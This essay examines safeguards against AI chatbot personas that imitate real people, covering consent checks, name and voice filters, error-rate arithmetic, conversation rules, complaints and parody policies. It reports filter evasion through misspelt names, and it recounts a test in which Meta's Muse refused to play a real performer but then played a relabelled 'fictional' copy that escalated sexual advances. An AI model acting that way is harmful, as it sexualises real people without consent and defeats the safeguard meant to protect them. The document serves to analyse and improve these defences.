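The weakest check is asking users to tick a box confirming that they have consent. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that in March 2026, people could upload pictures of others to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, after attesting that everyone shown had consented. Users can lie, although a lie gives the company a clear reason to close the account. In a complaint against the voice-cloning company Speechify, the Consumer Federation of America argued that self-certification gave "no meaningful protection", particularly as people could open accounts under false identities.

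A live recording is harder to fake. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent*, from a company that hosts AI models, recommends roughly this procedure:

1. The system produces a new sentence that names the cloning model and states the speaker's consent.
2. The speaker reads it into a microphone. The system does not accept an uploaded file, which could be an edited version of an older recording.
3. The system makes the clone only if the spoken words match the sentence.

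Hugging Face concedes that someone could use another voice generator to produce the sentence. A later version might compare the recording with other samples of the speaker's voice. ElevenLabs also verifies users of its professional cloning tool (*Safety*).

Voice checks cannot stop someone from making a text persona of a celebrity, because that requires no recording. They also cannot establish consent for the dead, whose heirs would have to supply documents instead. A platform can avoid some of these difficulties by tying a persona to an existing account. Meta did this with the AI versions of Instagram creators described in Tech.co's *Meta Launches Tool to Create Digital AI Doppelgängers*. The link to an account makes the authorised persona easier to identify, but it does not prevent a stranger from building an unauthorised one.

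Even genuine consent may not cover what the persona later says. In 2023, Fortune asked Meta's licensed character with the YouTube star MrBeast's face for its favourite flavour of his chocolate brand, and it replied that it liked pizza. This was harmless, but a licensed persona of a doctor could recommend a treatment she considers dangerous. A useful licence would therefore specify which subjects and products the persona may discuss, whether sexual content is allowed, how long the permission lasts and how the person can withdraw it. The company would then need to turn those terms into instructions and filters, which can fail like any others.

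Companies and performers have also disagreed about who should have to act first. When Meta launched its opt-out picture generator, Muse Image, on 7 July 2026, the talent agency CAA asked it to make protection "the default on Muse Image, not the exception", and SAG-AFTRA posted instructions for finding the setting, Tubefilter (2026) reported. Three days later, Meta announced it was withdrawing the feature, according to the law firm CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026).

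Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* reports that OpenAI at first left it to celebrities to opt out of Sora 2. The company tightened its rules in October 2025 after complaints from the actor Bryan Cranston and SAG-AFTRA.

Opting out works only for people who know that the product exists and can find the setting. An opt-in system protects everyone else, including people who have never used the platform, but it also excludes nearly all ridicule, since few people would consent to being mocked. Under either system, a setting inside one app does not help ordinary people find or challenge copies elsewhere on the web, according to criticism of Sora published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

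### Screening new personas

Names are the easiest thing for a filter to check, but also the easiest for users to disguise. When Character.AI removed a group of fictional characters and added them to its blocklists, most of the exact names disappeared but "Harold Putter" and "Dany Dragonlady" survived, according to TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI*. ARPU's *Meta's AI Chatbot Tool Abused to Create Bots Depicting Hitler, Jesus*, citing an NBC investigation, reports that a misspelt celebrity name also got past Meta's review of AI Studio bots. A filter that also looks for near matches will catch more of these names, but it will also flag more people whose real names resemble a celebrity's.

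A picture filter compares a new profile picture with reference pictures of the people it is meant to protect. Reference pictures of celebrities such as Taylor Swift are easy to collect, but a database of private people's faces would itself be a privacy risk, and OpenAI forbids using its services for facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. The filter may also miss a drawing that any fan would recognise.

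ElevenLabs screens voices against a list of "no-go voices." By its 2024 election update, *An update on our preparation for elections*, the list included hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities. According to *What are No-Go Voices?*, the restriction applies to prominent public figures, so it would stop a comedian who wanted a senator's voice for a joke about school lunches, but not someone who wanted to clone a former partner's voice. The company admits that its safeguards sometimes block legitimate users and miss malicious ones.

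Even a filter with a low error rate can make a large number of mistakes. Suppose users create 1,000,000 personas, of which 2 percent imitate real people without consent, and a filter catches 95 percent of those imitations but wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. It would miss 1,000 imitations and wrongly flag 19,600 other personas.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates a real person without consent | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
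| Everything else | 19,600 | 960,400 | 980,000 |

Slightly more than half of the 38,600 flags are wrong, because legitimate personas outnumber those that imitate real people by 49 to 1. If 20 percent of new personas imitated real people, about 92 percent of the same filter's flags would be correct. A company therefore cannot judge a filter by its catch rate alone.

If the platform deletes everything the filter flags, it will delete 19,600 legitimate personas. Some might be invented characters with a celebrity's surname, and others might be licensed personas whose permission the filter failed to find. Their creators need a way to appeal to a person who can look at the evidence, but many will not appeal. If one in ten did and all of them won, 17,640 legitimate personas would still be deleted.

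It would be better to review flagged personas before deleting them. At three minutes each, the 38,600 flagged personas would take 1,930 hours to review, or roughly a year's work for one reviewer, which a large platform can afford. The company could also set the filter to flag fewer personas. If it caught 80 percent of the imitations and wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of the rest, the wrong flags would fall to 4,900, but the missed imitations would rise from 1,000 to 4,000.

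The calculation also counts every unauthorised imitation as a correct flag. If 500 of the 20,000 were genuine parodies that the platform allows, the original filter would flag about 475 of them. Matching a name or a voice identifies the person but doesn't show whether the persona mocks them.

### Rules during a conversation

Screening personas at creation misses any that a user sets up by asking a general assistant to play a real person. It also cannot account for every reply an approved persona might give. Companies therefore need rules that apply during conversations.

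| Rule for personas of real people | What it stops | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never claim to be the person | A bot assuring a confused user that it is the singer | A sincere question looks like part of the role-play |
| No sexual content | Sexual chats and pictures that use someone's identity | The user renames the character or calls it fictional |
| No invitations to meet | An invented address that somebody travels to | The model hints at a meeting without naming a place |
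| No endorsements | Product recommendations the person never made | Praise for a brand comes up in casual conversation |
| No professional advice | Treatment recommendations in a real doctor's name | The model presents the advice as general information |

Some published policies contain parts of this list. OpenAI bars its customers from implying that an AI has professional credentials. Character.AI tells users not to seek or give medical, legal, financial or tax advice, according to ConductAtlas. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that in January 2026 xAI used technical measures, not just a written rule, to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. A block on picture editing does not affect sexual conversations in text.

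If a company puts rules limiting a persona only in the model's instructions, they can conflict with the instructions for playing it. When Gausen and colleagues told models never to admit being AI, an added rule requiring disclosure on request usually failed. A separate program that checks each reply before the user sees it is not playing the persona, so a role-play is less likely to override it. The check adds a delay, which is most noticeable in voice calls, and it also makes mistakes.

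A parodist may also have good reason to break one of these rules. For example, a television doctor's persona might prescribe vitamins for a broken leg, which is medical advice in a real person's name. The checker should allow this because nobody could use the advice, but it should become much stricter if the user then asks about real chest pain. A senator's persona can boast about being the finest senator alive, but it should break character when someone sincerely asks whether they are talking to the senator.

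A persistent notice is easier to enforce because the interface can display it without relying on the model. Anthropic requires companies that build consumer chatbots on its models to tell users they are talking to an AI, either at the start of each session or in the product interface. A notice in the interface is better for a persona, since an opening notice soon scrolls away.

### Muse and the "fictional" performer

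Muse, Meta's general assistant, is open to adults only. 林 (2026) reported in *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* that Muse's terms of 8 September forbid non-consensual intimate images and violations of other people's privacy. The terms do not rule out sexual conversation, and a Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told *Wired* that adults could choose to have it. The important question was therefore how Muse would respond when the character in such a conversation was a real person.

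The adult performer Vanniall tested Muse by posing as a fan preparing to meet her at a convention, Cole reported in 404 Media on 12 November 2026. Muse refused to play her as someone who never says no. She then suggested that it look up her work to see what she would accept, but it refused again, replying that her professional work did not amount to personal consent.

Muse was willing to play an indistinguishable "fictional" version instead, and that version went along with sexual advances and escalated them. The role-play included a scenario based on a real incident in which a fan had ignored Vanniall's refusals, and Muse encouraged the behaviour. Muse also generated images resembling real women, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* (2026).

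Early in the chat, Muse found Vanniall's public complaints about deepfakes of her that she often could not get removed, so it had good evidence that she would object to being imitated. Because Vanniall was the user, nobody in this chat was imitated against their will, and one performer's test cannot show how often Muse behaves this way. But Muse treated her as an ordinary fan, so an ordinary fan could probably have obtained the same result.

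The protection failed because it depended on how the chat described the character. A parody label has the same weakness, because the creator can add it in a second without changing the face, the voice or the conversation.

A rule based on recognisability would apply if people familiar with Vanniall could identify her from the persona, even if its creator called her fictional. To avoid the rule, a creator would have to alter the likeness until people no longer recognised her, and the persona would then do her much less harm. The online marketplace 3DExport comes close to this approach in its *Real Person Likeness, Deepfake, and AI-Generated Content Policy*, which bans sexual depictions of real people without their written consent, "even if the content is labeled as parody, satire, or fictional".

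A company could test whether a persona is recognisable as a real person by using software to compare faces and voices, or by showing samples to people who know the person's work. FIRE observes that even casual fans of Bob Dylan can identify his songs by his voice. The test should cover the whole chat, because a user may name a performer in the first message and give her a different name in the tenth. Testing works less well for private people, whom neither the software nor a moderator is likely to recognise, so they would have to rely on complaints.

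A persona should not be unacceptable just because it is recognisable, since parody depends on recognition. Recognisability is more useful for deciding when other rules apply. If a persona is recognisable, the system should block sexual content and invitations to meet, however the persona is labelled, but still allow mockery.

### Complaints, removal and appeal

A complaint system is meant to catch what the filters miss, but it can fail even when several people report the same thing. In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly AI-generated, of a woman whose underwear was briefly visible. According to *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a 2026 decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, Meta's automated system flagged the video the following day. Two users reported it, and one of them, a friend of the woman, appealed. No human reviewed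 any of this until the Board took up the case.

Meta's experts left the video up for adults, partly because the woman, who had already closed her account, had not reported it herself. The Oversight Board ordered its removal and held that AI impersonation is "non-consensual by default". It also recommended that Meta let users name friends or relatives who can report sexual imitations on their behalf.

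Meta objected that strangers might make false claims about pictures that adults had shared willingly. Letting users name trusted people in advance largely answers that objection, but it doesn't help someone without an account. A workable complaint form has to be open to non-users and to anyone acting for them who can give some proof of the relationship.

Chatbots make complaints harder because the person imitated cannot see other people's conversations. She may learn about a persona only from a fan's screenshot. If the persona came from a general-purpose assistant, she has no profile page to report, and the company would have to block role-play as her across the whole service. If the persona has a page, deleting it may achieve little when another user can rebuild it in a few minutes. Adding her name and picture to the filter that checks new personas would make rebuilding harder, but the filter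 would also flag more personas by mistake.

The company should handle some complaints faster than others. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a notice, and such images seldom raise a difficult question about humour. A politician's complaint about a mocking persona does raise one, so the company should normally leave the persona running until a reviewer has read a sample of its conversations. The NO FAKES Act would instead require companies to remove some replicas on request.

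In its *Impersonation policy*, YouTube tells reviewers to consider whether material is parody or satire and whether it features public officials or well-known people. ElevenLabs and OpenAI let users appeal enforcement decisions. ConductAtlas found that Character.AI's guidelines allow permanent bans but describe no appeal.

The person imitated also needs a way to appeal, because the company may wrongly decide to keep a persona. Instead of deleting a persona, the company can remove its realistic voice, stop it from inventing votes the person never cast, or turn off its pictures while leaving the jokes.

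### Records and outside audits

A reviewer who receives a complaint about a chatbot needs to know what it was told to do and what it said. The company should keep the persona's instructions and any later changes, evidence of consent, the model version, and the outcome of every flag, complaint and appeal. The company also needs a sample of conversations, since instructions to mock a senator do not prove that the model did so. But users confide in chatbots, so a complete archive would endanger their privacy. Keeping records for only a short time and removing users' names would reduce the risk.

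Marks in the output can help trace clips that leave the platform. OpenAI told users in March 2026 that every Sora video carried visible and invisible signs of its origin, and that staff could use internal image and audio searches to trace videos back to Sora. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre has published criticism that people can easily remove such marks and that platforms apply them inconsistently. SpaceXSI prohibits its users from removing watermarks, but someone planning to deceive is unlikely to obey.

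Much of the public evidence about celebrity bots comes from journalists and campaigners who opened accounts and tried the bots. Their tests can show that a control failed, but not how often it fails or how many legitimate personas it removes. An outside auditor with access to the company's records could estimate both by checking random samples of approved and rejected personas.

In the screening example, a random sample of 1,000 approved personas would contain only about one unauthorised imitation. To find more, the auditor would need a much larger sample or have to search deliberately for disguised names, familiar voices and characters that users had merely called fictional. The findings would be most useful if the company could neither choose the test cases nor suppress the results.

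### Three policies for parody

A company that can enforce its rules still has to decide which parodies to allow. It could require consent from every real person depicted, allow anything with a parody label, or allow a persona only if it mocks its target and avoids realistic imitation. The table applies these policies to five personas labeled as parody and made without consent.

| Persona | Consent for everyone | Labelled parody | Mockery without realism |
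|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon senator who boasts of taking children's sandwiches | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same senator with a cloned voice | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Lifelike, flirtatious pop singer | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Cartoon classmate, ridiculed for his stammer | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Dead comedian's cloned voice, joking about the news | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |

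Requiring consent gives the most protection to people who cannot afford a lawyer or do not know that a persona of them exists. A person imitated by a bot would not have to prove that the bot made money or that anyone believed it. Moderators would only need to establish whether the person had agreed, not whether the bot was funny. The policy also lets singers decide whether to license a persona.

Requiring consent would badly harm political satire, and if all the largest suppliers of models did so, satirists would have few good tools left. Someone would also have to consent for the dead. Heirs can do this for a teenager who died recently, but not for Socrates. A cut-off of 100 years after death, like the one in Meta's AI Studio rules, would still rule out Albert Einstein, whose name Character.AI gives as an example for a character.

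A company that allows labelled parody does not have to decide what counts as satire. Moderators judging satire of a president would make mistakes, and both his supporters and his opponents would suspect bias. The policy also lets a comedian without a lawyer publish immediately. Earlier experiments on social media posts found that humour labels can reduce false belief. The *Community Guidelines and Policies* of Cantina, a platform for AI characters, require express consent for impersonating real people, except in parody that is clear from the bot's profile.

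If a label is the only condition, a flirtatious persona of a singer is allowed as readily as a parody of a senator. A bully could make a bot of a classmate as long as it was labelled, and a bereaved family could do nothing about a labelled imitation of their daughter. Labels would also make deadpan political satire less effective.

The third policy protects jokes like the *Cardtoons* baseball cards while blocking most substitutes for a licensed persona. It also limits the damage when somebody copies a clip without its label, since few people would mistake a cartoon with a squeaky voice for the senator. Text-only personas have no face or voice to exaggerate, so the company would have to require obvious exaggeration in their replies.

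The exemption would still restrict political satire considerably. The fake Harris advertisement would not qualify because it relied on an imitation of her voice. A cartoon Taylor Swift complaining about ticket prices would not qualify either, because the joke is not about her. Moderators would have to identify the target of each joke, which even courts find difficult.

The policy would need an additional rule for private people, because it would otherwise allow a cartoon persona that ridicules a classmate, which is mockery and not realistic. It would allow a caricature that made fun of a dead comedian's routines but block a convincing revival of his act. It would also block a serious Einstein persona in a physics lesson unless the company made an exception for education.

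A company could instead require consent for private people and apply the third policy to public figures. It would then have to decide who counts as a public figure. JanitorAI, another persona platform, allows widely recognised celebrities but not influencers, streamers or sex workers. That rule would protect Vanniall but not Taylor Swift. ElevenLabs' list of blocked voices, by contrast, covers only prominent people.
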